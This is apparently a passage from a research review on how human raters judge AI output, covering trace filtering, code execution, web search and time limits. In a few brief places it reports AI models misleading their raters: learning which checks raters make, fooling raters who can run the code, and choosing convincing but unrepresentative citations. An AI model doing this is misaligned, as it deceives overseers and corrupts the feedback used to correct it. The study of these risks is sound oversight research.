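The value of $r$ for *errors* may be well below 86%, because HANSEL selects the evidence behind the agent's answer. The model's instructions are to discard abandoned plans and pages with connection errors, and the researchers didn't count failed attempts as evidence when they marked the traces by hand. This makes sense for a question about the cheapest flat in Detroit. In the Lisbon booking, however, the rater most needs to see the error page that followed the first press of "pay", and HANSEL may discard it because it looks like a failed attempt.

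Showing raters only selected material can sometimes make missing evidence easier to notice. In one run, a web agent was asked to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from memory, without consulting a web page. A list of pages supporting that answer would be empty, which would show raters the problem more clearly than anything in the full log.

A filter also changes the kind of mistake raters make. Ten raters who skim a full trace skip different parts, so some of them may come across the error, but if they all read the same filtered version, they all miss whatever the filter removed. In Lang and colleagues' model, the filtered version is now the observation. Luo and colleagues' results contain a hint of this problem. With one of the coding agents, reviewers guided by questions found 58 problems that reviewers with only the diff missed, but they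 also missed 28 that the diff-only reviewers found.

Letting raters open the full trace is a weak safeguard. HANSEL's participants had that option, but they turned to the full trace first in only 2 of the 46 correct submissions. Fixed rules could protect the most obvious evidence, for example by requiring the filter to keep every payment, every message sent to another person and every error the software recorded. Developers could also measure how much filtering harms ratings by giving a random sample of runs to two groups of raters. One group would see the full runs, with enough time to read everything, and the other would see the filtered versions. If the first group rejects runs that the second accepts, developers can check which pages the filter left out.

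## Letting raters run the code

When an agent has written a program, raters can run it to get evidence that no filter could find in the trace. There is good reason to expect this to help, but the experiments with people are small, and the larger comparisons use AI judges.

### What running adds to reading

A rater who judges a program by reading it has to work out what each line will do, and can get it wrong. *CoSQA+* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Someone searches for Python code that creates a folder if it doesn't already exist. One candidate, a function called `make_folder`, splits a path at its slashes and creates any missing folders, but its loop stops one piece early. When a test ran it with `test_folder/sub_folder`, it created `test_folder` but not `sub_folder`.

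A good programmer could spot this by reading the loop closely. A rater who runs the function only has to look for the folder.

A rater who runs the code still has to interpret the request to decide what the code should do. The function's input is named `file_path`, so its author may have expected the last part of the path to be a file, in which case leaving it out is correct. Gong and colleagues' system rejected the function because the search query asked for a folder.

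### How many inputs to try

Each run shows what a program does with one input. Suppose a program gives a wrong result on a share $f$ of all inputs, and a rater tries $n$ inputs at random and recognises any wrong result. The chance of catching the fault is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a program is wrong on 10% of inputs, three random tests will reveal an error 27% of the time, and ten will reveal one 65% of the time. Reaching 90% takes 22 tests. If the program is wrong on only 1% of inputs, ten tests will reveal an error less than 10% of the time.

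These figures are too optimistic for a rater who doesn't always know the right answer. If the rater recognises only half of the wrong results, ten tests catch the 10% fault 40% of the time.

Raters don't choose inputs at random, and how much they learn from running the code depends on which inputs they choose. A rater who suspects that a program mishandles ties can write one input with a tie in it and find out. But if the fault affects only unusual inputs, a rater who tries ten ordinary ones may learn little after the first.

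### A rating session, step by step

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, describe a public website where people compare programs written by two AI models. Visitors write their own requests and act as unpaid raters. A session goes like this:

1. The rater asks for a program, such as a web page for planning events and collecting replies. Two models, whose names the rater can't see, each write one.
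2. The platform extracts the code from each answer, installs any libraries it needs and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory.
3. The results appear side by side. They may be working web pages, games or charts, or just printed output and error messages. The platform waits until both programs have run before showing either, so that a faster model doesn't win votes for its speed.
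4. The rater tries out the programs. In one event-planner session, the rater picked a date, entered a time and a video link, typed a placeholder name and checked that the page accepted the event.
5. The rater can edit the code and run it again, or ask for changes. The event-planner rater complained that the page looked boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours, then created a more detailed event and checked that it appeared in the list.
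6. The rater votes for one of the programs, a tie, or "both bad", and can add verdicts on particular qualities such as correctness or efficiency. The platform then reveals which models wrote them.

The platform collected more than 14,000 sessions in five months. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes after dropping conversations with fewer than two turns and those in which no code ran.

Zhuo and colleagues analysed recordings of 5,557 sessions in which raters clicked or typed in a running program, and 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to notice a blank page or a dead button, but not to try many inputs. Such brief testing could also let a model learn which checks raters usually make. In one experiment, a trained model misled raters even though they could run its code.

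To check the votes, two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 of the comparisons and made their own judgments. One agreed with the original votes 80% of the time and the other 86%, and they agreed with each other 83% of the time. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to differences in how people used the programs. Two programs can both run successfully but respond differently to a particular input, and a rater who never tries that input won't see the difference.

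BigCodeArena doesn't measure how much running code improves people's judgement, because it has no control group who judged the same programs without running them. The two programmers also ran the code, so their agreement is evidence that the votes are fairly repeatable, but it doesn't show that running the code made them more accurate. Zhuo and colleagues give a persuasive example: two versions of a photo gallery look equally plausible as code, but only one displays properly. However, a web page is a favourable case for running code, because much of what the rater wants to know is how it looks.

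The platform also made programs easy to run by instructing the models to put everything in one self-contained file. Many real programs are harder to set up. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, point out that code may be incomplete or need particular hardware and exact versions of other software. A rater who can't get an agent's program to start doesn't know whether the program or the sandbox is at fault.

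### Experiments with people

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people judge code better when running it takes less effort. Seventeen people, mostly students, had ten minutes for each of two Python tasks. They received five AI-written suggestions per task and had to produce a program they were satisfied with. Nine ran code by pressing a button and had to add print commands to see what was happening inside it. The other eight used live programming, in which the editor reruns the program after every change and shows each variable's value beside the code.

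All six failures to judge the suggestions correctly, three on each task, came from the group without the live display. The groups were so small that this could be chance ($p = 0.21$ on each task). Both groups could run code, so the experiment compares easy execution with laborious execution, not running code with reading it.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of letters in a text, breaking ties alphabetically. Three people accepted a program that handled ties incorrectly. One of them never ran the code. The other two ran one suggestion on the example provided, which contained a tie, but they saw only the final answer and didn't notice. Five of the eight people with the live display found the problem because they could see two pairs with the same count.

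A rater can run a program on an input that triggers an error and still miss the error if the screen shows only the result. Showing raters the program's intermediate values may help them more than a few extra tests would.

One of the three people who accepted the faulty program had also relied on a comment in the code as evidence that it resolved ties alphabetically. Comments can mislead AI judges too. One judge model that Liu and colleagues trained to pick the correct program was 59.5% accurate with comments removed and 53.3% accurate with them left in. Comments don't affect what a program does when it runs, so a test would expose a false comment.

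On the other task, which involved a table of data about dogs, the three people who failed ran out of time. One of them had run all five suggestions, adding and changing print commands each time, and lost track of which had looked promising.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system meant to spare people the work of inventing inputs. TiCoder has an AI model write several candidate programs and several tests, then runs every test on every candidate. It shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly, so that either answer rules out about half of them. For example, if the request is for a program that recognises lowercase words joined by an underscore, the test may be whether `aa_bb_cc` should count. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the candidates that accept it.

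In an experiment with 15 programmers, participants were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly with TiCoder than with an ordinary coding assistant, and they reported less mental effort. TiCoder's tests also remove some bad candidates and prompt people to think about what they want, which may have contributed to these results. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for running the code alone.

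The procedure also depends on the user knowing the right answers. When Fakhoury and colleagues simulated a user who always answered correctly, asking up to five questions raised the accuracy of the generated code by an average of 46 percentage points. A paid rater usually has only the text of someone else's request and may have to guess whether `aa_bb_cc` should count.

Gong and colleagues provide the largest comparison involving people, although it isn't a controlled experiment on the effect of running code. The task was to decide whether a Python function did what a web search query asked for. For 1,000 pairs of queries and functions, three experts wrote test programs, ran them and settled on gold labels. People who judged the pairs without test programs matched the gold labels 89.1% of the time. A system of AI agents that wrote and ran its own tests matched them 93.9% of the time.

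That gap doesn't show how much tests would help people, because the more accurate labels came from AI agents. The gold labels also came from testing, which favours any method that tests. Many of the queries were vague, and a person would be marked wrong for a reasonable reading that differed from the experts'. When Gong and colleagues examined ten of the agents' apparent errors, they attributed three to ambiguous queries and three to mistakes by the human experts.

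The consistency results are more encouraging. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.82 among the experts with test programs and 0.60 among people without them. Tests probably help because they show what the code does and also require each rater to decide exactly what it should do.

### AI judges with and without execution

AI judges make it easy to run the comparison that BigCodeArena lacks. Zhuo and colleagues had 15 models predict the raters' votes, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as printed output and screenshots. The table shows the share of votes that four of these models predicted correctly.

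| AI judge | Code only | Code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges did better with the results, by 2 to 9 points. The two that did worse were both versions of InternVL3. Some of the biggest gains were on diagrams. Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved from 56% to 77% on them, but only from 62% to 66% on web pages. A screenshot shows everything in a diagram, but for a web page the judges had only the opening view and couldn't click on anything.

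Some improvement is unsurprising, because the raters who voted had seen the programs run. A judge that sees the same attractive page as the raters can predict that they will like it, whether or not the program works properly.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using pairs in which one program was known to be correct. Each pair contained a correct solution to one of 310 difficult programming-competition problems and a failed attempt by GPT-4. LLM judges without tools picked the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. They may have preferred GPT-4's code because its style resembled their own. Letting the judges run code raised the accuracy of one from 38% to 72%.

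On easy problems, where the best judges were already right more than 97% of the time, code execution lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. The researchers suggest that the extra steps introduced errors. Code execution also did little for difficult mathematics problems, where accuracy stayed at around 56%. It seems to be most useful when reading alone would mislead raters, and a developer who gives it to them for every task may make them less accurate on some.

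Gong and colleagues' results suggest another condition, which is that the tests have to work. They tried several versions of their system:

| What the AI agents did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judged from reading alone | 87.3% |
| Wrote tests but didn't run them | 85.2% |
| Wrote tests and imagined the results | 85.3% |
| Wrote tests and ran them as written | 85.4% |
| Wrote tests, repaired the broken ones and ran them | 93.9% |

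Running tests didn't help the agents until they dealt with tests that crashed, often because a library was missing. Raters would probably have the same trouble if their sandbox mostly returned set-up errors. These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and a person may respond differently to a confusing error message. Still, it would be sensible to check how often raters' tests run properly before concluding whether running code helps them.

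### Qualities that a test run doesn't show

Liu and colleagues' 2024 study suggests which faults developers find and which they miss. Eighteen software developers compared pairs of programs in which one was known to be more correct, faster or more secure. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. If they didn't choose between the programs, the pair counted as half right. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

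| Quality | Accuracy | No choice made | Accuracy when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

The developers were most accurate on correctness, which they noted they could check by testing the code by hand. The study didn't compare people who ran the code with people who only read it, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from testing. But higher accuracy on correctness makes sense, because an ordinary test run can reveal whether code works.

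Running a program can immediately show a rater that its answer is wrong, but it shows much less about speed, because slow and fast programs give the same output and both finish almost instantly on a small input. The researchers determined which program was faster by counting processor instructions on inputs designed to strain the programs. A rater who could only run the code on a short example would not have this evidence.

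Security is even harder to judge, because a vulnerable program usually works correctly until someone gives it a hostile input, and a rater has to know what such an input would look like. The developers seldom picked the vulnerable program, as the last column shows, and they saw no difference in nearly three quarters of the pairs. None of them reported low confidence in their security labels, so asking raters how sure they are wouldn't have revealed the problem.

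A missed difference of this kind matters for training even if raters never prefer insecure code. Only about a quarter of the pairs would give a reward model a clear preference to learn from, so the policy would get correspondingly little extra reward for writing secure code. Lang and Forré's example of the missed vulnerability has the same problem.

Developers could narrow the gap by also showing raters the output of more specialised tools. Liu and colleagues got their gold labels for security from software that scans code for known kinds of vulnerability, and raters could read its warnings next to the program's output. The scanner would still miss flaws it wasn't built to detect, and a rater who saw no warnings might take that as a sign that the program was safe.

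## Letting raters search the web

Raters can check a program by running it, but they have to look up a factual statement. A search engine gives them evidence that is in neither their memory nor the model's answer, but they must decide which pages to believe.

### Fact-checking as a rating task

Suppose a model states that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. A careful rater first splits this into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is large compared with what people need. The rater then searches for sources on each claim and finds that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. The last step is to judge whether these sources support the claims. The example comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of how well people do this kind of checking. In that study,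 a sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

A rater's label can depend on choices the rater may not notice making. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) fixed these choices in advance for 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. They gave each claim a reference date, because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. They accepted evidence only from a list of 1,397 web domains, such as government sites and newspapers. They also recorded whether each claim answered the question or was an aside, and found that only a quarter answered it directly. A rater who only counts errors would give a wrong answer about whether Japanese ambulances are free the same weight as an error in an aside.

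People agree fairly well about whether a source supports a claim. Two more annotators labeled 50 of Niwa and colleagues' claims after seeing the passages behind the original labels, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. Overstated claims are harder to agree on. One of those two people accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 rejected, and the researchers think the model was stricter about claims that went slightly beyond their sources.

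### Checking only the sources a model supplies

Early systems gave raters the evidence so that they didn't have to search for it. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and quote passages in support of its answers. Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers using these passages instead of doing their own research, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which attaches one word-for-word quotation to each answer. Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The reward model was given the same quotation as the raters, not the page it came from.

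A quotation can support an answer that isn't true. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. When raters saw the answers without quotations, next to the benchmark's own right and wrong answers, they judged only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Having to quote a source encourages such answers, because few pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a truthful answer would have had little to quote.

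A model that chooses the evidence can leave out anything that contradicts its answer. Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's training rewards it for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) adds that raters who check only citations miss uncited claims and can't tell when a cited source is outdated or disputed. Raters need to search the web themselves to catch these problems.

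### How accurately people check facts

Jain and colleagues let raters search freely. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers then tested 475 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. These raters had passed a general competence filter but weren't selected for skill at checking facts. They saw the whole answer with one sentence to check, researched it online and chose a verdict. The researchers counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate".

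Single ratings matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. Raters worked quickly, at about 25 sentences an hour. Taking the majority vote for each sentence, from an average of 5.5 ratings, raised accuracy to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same vote.)

If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of judging any given sentence correctly and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The majority's actual accuracy was lower, which suggests that raters tend to misjudge the same sentences, perhaps because their searches lead to the same pages.

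The paper reports only accuracy, so it isn't clear whether raters erred more often by accepting false sentences or by rejecting true ones. All the raters could search, so the results also don't show how much searching helped.

### Sending the difficult cases to people

Jain and colleagues also built an AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split sentences into claims, search for sources and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as a confidence score.

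The AI rater was more accurate than the human raters overall, but less accurate on sentences where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence score of 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human raters' majority vote. Using the human raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

The gain is small because the raters corrected a net of only about 30 sentences. Most of the AI's mistakes, about 125, were in the other 1,638 sentences, which no person checked under this scheme. Even perfect raters could therefore have raised the overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the cut-off may work less well on new sentences.

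### Which kinds of help work

The next question was whether the AI's research could help people with the difficult sentences, even though its verdicts on them were worse than theirs. Jain and colleagues compared ten groups, with about 72 people in each. One group worked without help. Eight saw different selections from the AI's output:

- its search queries and results;
- evidence, meaning word-for-word quotations it had picked from those results;
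- its reasoning about each claim;
- its verdicts;
- its confidence score.

The last group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table shows the average accuracy of single ratings on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
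| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent this overreliance, and showing a verdict with a confidence score but no evidence also caused it. Showing only the overall verdict also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount.

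Raters who saw only search results and evidence gained eight points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong. The AI may often have found useful pages but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. These raters didn't see its conclusion, so they had to draw their own.

Search results alone made little difference, and neither did the opposing arguments. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments, which came with twice as much text as any other kind of help.

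The ranking depends partly on which sentences people had to judge. Compared with no help, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts added about 15 points when the AI was right and took away about 16 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same on sentences where the AI was right 90% of the time, the average gain would be about 12 points, more than evidence alone would add. But a developer who trusts the AI's confident verdicts doesn't need raters for those sentences, which leaves raters with the ones where seeing a verdict is most likely to mislead them.

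Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Those who worked alone did better on the sentences that the AI had got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but those who saw the AI's verdicts still relied on them too much.

The advantage of evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. Evidence was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy ($p = 0.023$). With nine independent comparisons, at least one result that strong would appear about 19% of the time even if no kind of help worked.

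### How the benefit disappeared with practice

Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence to take a majority vote, so they reran the evidence version and let anyone from the earlier experiments take part. The majority verdicts of these 264 raters were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two points higher than with the first group's unaided votes.

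Evidence may not explain all of that two-point gain, because many of the later raters had probably done the task before. In a third wave of experiments with the same pool of people, single unaided ratings were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Raters may have improved with practice, or the less able ones may have stopped taking part. The combined system now reached 90.3% with unaided majority votes and 90.5% with evidence, so evidence added almost nothing in this fairer comparison.

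The AI's full output made these more experienced raters less accurate. Those who saw its evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores judged 70.0% of the difficult sentences correctly, compared with 74.1% for those who worked alone. A developer who tests a fact-checking aid on new raters would therefore need to test it again a few months later, once the raters have more experience.

### When searching misleads

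There is some evidence that raters judge facts better when they can search the web. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) compared ways of having people judge 374 news-like articles. Those who had to search for evidence and supply a link agreed with journalists more than those who did no research. However, some of the improvement may have come from less careful people dropping out because of the extra work.

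Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that searching can also make people believe false stories. In five experiments, Americans judged popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the gold label. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching changed the share of articles people rated as true.

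| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with other people | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1* |
| 3. As 2, but months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0* |
| 5. Searchers compared with other people, using Google | +10.7 | +15 |

(An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.)

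In experiments 1 and 5, searching raised belief in true articles at least as much as in false ones. People seem to have become more willing to accept what they read, rather than worse at telling true from false. In the other three experiments, belief rose more for false articles than for true ones, which suggests people did get worse at telling them apart. However, those experiments compare each person's first verdict with their second, so part of the change may come from asking people to judge the same article twice.

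In experiment 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their verdict to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article changed theirs to "false". Searching can therefore lead a rater to abandon a correct verdict.

Aslett and colleagues think the main cause is what they call data voids, topics on which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. In experiment 5, they recorded people's queries and results with a browser extension. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites. It neither rose nor fell among those who saw only very reliable sites. The researchers didn't randomly assign the results, so people who got unreliable ones may have differed in other ways.

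The reliability of the search results depended heavily on the query. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% for other queries. One false article claimed that COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates could cause an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches that included "famine" but not "engineered" never did.

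These results may not apply directly to paid raters. The participants were members of the public with brief instructions, and they did their searches between 2019 and 2021. The articles were recent and often came from sites known for poor reporting, whereas many sentences in a chatbot's answers concern settled facts. The gold labels are also uncertain. The fact-checkers' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.42, and when the researchers kept only the false articles whose verdict didn't depend on a single vote, the effect was no longer significant in two of four experiments.

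Other results are mixed. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* also reports that encouraging people to search raised their belief in both true and false news. Letting them see the full article and its source, however, helped them tell the two apart. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people who searched after watching misleading videos found the videos less credible than before.

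Raters face a similar risk when a model repeats a popular myth. If they paste the model's sentence into a search engine, they are likely to find pages that repeat the myth in similar words. Searching for the underlying fact in neutral terms and checking who runs each site is probably safer. Requiring raters to record their queries would let developers see whether they search this way.

### What a search can't settle

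Some claims can't be confirmed or refuted from any public source. Niwa and colleagues found at least one candidate page for all but two of their 1,913 claims, yet 29.2% were labeled "not enough information". Under their rules, this label normally means that none of three professional annotators could settle the claim from the pages provided, despite a cost of about $7.50 per claim. Some of these claims might have been answerable from sites outside the permitted list.

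Developers have to decide how raters should label claims they can find no support for. Jain and colleagues' scoring counts "unsupported" as inaccurate. A reward model trained on such labels would penalise a true but unpublished statement as much as a false one. Keeping "unsupported" as a separate label would let developers treat unsupported claims differently from false ones.

Raters cannot check many of an agent's claims by searching the web, because the claims concern what the agent did. A search would not show whether the passenger in the Lisbon example has a reservation.

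In other cases the sources exist, but finding and understanding them takes specialist knowledge. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on questions in their own fields, where each had published at least one first-author paper. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the other claims, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four fifths of the test claims contained planted errors, so about half or more of the specialists' mistakes were on those claims.

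The specialists did much better when they had evidence to compare. Over four rounds, increasingly capable AI systems challenged the existing labels and gave reasons, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from reviewing the same claims repeatedly, but it still suggests that the specialists had more trouble finding the relevant papers and fitting them together than understanding them. A rater from outside the field would also have trouble understanding the papers, and may not be able to tell which of two technical arguments is better even with unlimited access to the web.

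## Giving raters more time

Traces, test runs and web searches only help a rater who has time to use them. Allowing more time is also the simplest remedy, since it needs no new software and doesn't change what raters see. But most studies record how long people took instead of controlling it, so it is hard to tell how much an extra minute improves a label.

### Deadlines and chosen time

Comparing the accuracy of quick and slow labels can be misleading about whether more time helps, because raters may spend longer on harder items. Suppose raters spend one minute on each easy item and get 95% right, and five minutes on each hard item and get 70% right. The comparison would suggest that extra time makes raters worse, even if they would have got only 55% of the hard items right after one minute. Differences between raters can bias the comparison the other way. If conscientious raters are both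 slower and more accurate, slow labels will look better even if the extra minutes did nothing.

The developer therefore can't measure how time affects ratings by looking at how long raters choose to take. Assigning a deadline to some raters at random can reveal the effect, because hard items and careful people are then about equally common with and without the deadline.

Raters may also take longer just because they have more to read. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw an explanation. Those who saw the most persuasive explanations took much longer, but their decisions were no more accurate.

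### A story in 45 seconds

The clearest evidence that deadlines lower accuracy comes from a reading test. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles, most of which were a few thousand words long. They wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming, so they had workers from a single pool of 45 try each question with and without a time limit.

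With the time limit, people read the question and its four options for as long as they liked. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer. Without the limit, people read the whole text and answered 20 questions about it in about 50 to 60 minutes.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) later gave raters 100 of these questions, with at most five minutes per question. The table shows the average accuracy of individuals in both studies.

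| Time allowed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 48.2% |
| 5 minutes | 48.6% |
| No limit | 91.2% |

Getting half the answers right is less impressive than it sounds, because a guess is right a quarter of the time. If people either know the answer or guess among all four options, and $A$ is their accuracy, the share they know is

$$\frac{A - 0.25}{0.75}$$

That is about 31% in 45 seconds and 88% with no limit.

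Extra time probably helps less with most judgements than with these questions, because Pang and colleagues paid writers a bonus for each question that most people missed in 45 seconds but got right with unlimited time. The untimed readers also helped to set the gold labels, but that probably matters little, because the majority vote of three new readers matched the gold labels on 93.5% of a sample of 367 questions.

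Pang and colleagues also included some questions that people could answer with a quick search, such as who spoke a particular line. People got 83.8% of those right in the same 45 seconds. A short look can be enough when the evidence is in one place and the rater knows what to search for.

The five-minute result is more surprising, since raters had more than six times as long and seem to have done no better. But the two results are not fully comparable. Pang and colleagues paid their readers a bonus for each correct answer, and the readers' accuracy under the time limit rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. Bowman and colleagues' raters had no such bonus. The 48.6% is also an average of four people. It leaves out a fifth person, apparently a very fast reader, who scored 89% and would raise the average to about 57%.

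The gain may be this small because raters still had too little time to read most of the story. Bowman and colleagues estimate that a story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so most people would read at most a third of it in five minutes. If a question depends on how the parts of a story fit together, extra time may not help much until the rater has read most of it.

Help finding evidence can replace some of this reading. Raters averaged 76.8% in the same five minutes when they could question an AI model that had the story. They often asked it for quotations, which they could check by searching the text. The model alone scored 59% to 67%, depending on how the researchers prompted it.

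Raters can also make several judgements from one reading, which reduces the time each judgement takes. The untimed readers spent only about three minutes per question, because they read each text once and answered 20 questions about it. Once a rater has spent an hour on an agent's trace, a few more questions about the same trace should take little extra time.

### Time pressure and AI advice

Few experiments vary how long people have to judge AI output. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports two experiments on people making decisions with and without AI advice. In one, the same people worked both with and without time pressure. In the other, the researchers assigned each person to one condition, and those under pressure saw on-screen timers.

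When people saw the AI's advice first, time pressure cut their average time per decision from 48 to 39 seconds. Their accuracy was 74% without pressure and 72% with it, and overreliance was 51% and 56%. Each overreliance figure has a standard error of five points, so that difference could easily be due to chance. For people who worked without AI advice, time pressure cut the average from 63 to 41 seconds, and accuracy stayed about the same (58% and 59%).

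Raters may therefore be able to work somewhat faster than they choose to without making more mistakes. But the pressure to save nine seconds is mild, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if an hour's review were cut to ten minutes.

Other studies set a deadline without varying it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), 75 raters had 45 seconds to decide whether a model's solution to a maths problem was correct, and were told to guess if they ran out of time. A short limit suited this study because the researchers wanted solutions that people could check quickly. An experiment on models that learn to mislead their raters used limits of three and ten minutes. Without a comparison group that had more time, such studies can't show how many mistakes the deadline caused.

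Deadlines may also change how people check. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) interviewed people who had used AI in hackathons, which are short programming contests. They said they usually accepted code in pieces small enough to review, but under time pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which time pressure made people rely more on tools. A hurried rater with a long trace might similarly rely on the agent's own summary.

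The hackathon participants also said they couldn't reliably tell whether the AI's output was correct in areas they didn't fully understand, a limit unrelated to how much time they had.

### Twenty minutes of research without expertise

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested what people can do with plenty of time but little specialist knowledge. They recruited 106 freelancers and gave each of them 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options. Participants:

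1. stated how likely they thought each option was;
2. read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always, and revised their probabilities;
3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final verdict.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time after their research, and a second group, who also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up, were right 73% of the time. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without research would have done at least as well as either group. Participants may have caught some of GPT-4's mistakes, but if so, they rejected at least as many of its correct answers.

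On average, participants' research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct option. But people who simply became surer of everything GPT-4 said would show the same pattern, because three quarters of its answers were correct. Participants did become more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

Lack of skill is one explanation. For each question GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that at least one suggestion would probably lead a non-expert in a useful direction. People who had the suggestions still did no better, so they may have had trouble using what they found. Recchia and colleagues emphasise confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Both explanations could be true, since someone who can't assess a legal argument has little reason to reject the one GPT-4 has just given them.

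The experiment doesn't compare 20 minutes with a shorter limit, but an earlier experiment suggests that the last few minutes added little. In that one, people spent about seven minutes per question talking to a chatbot, without web access. They scored 71%, and the model alone again scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues suspected that seven minutes was too short, so for the second experiment they allowed more time, added web access and recruited more committed people. Accuracy rose by only two or three points.

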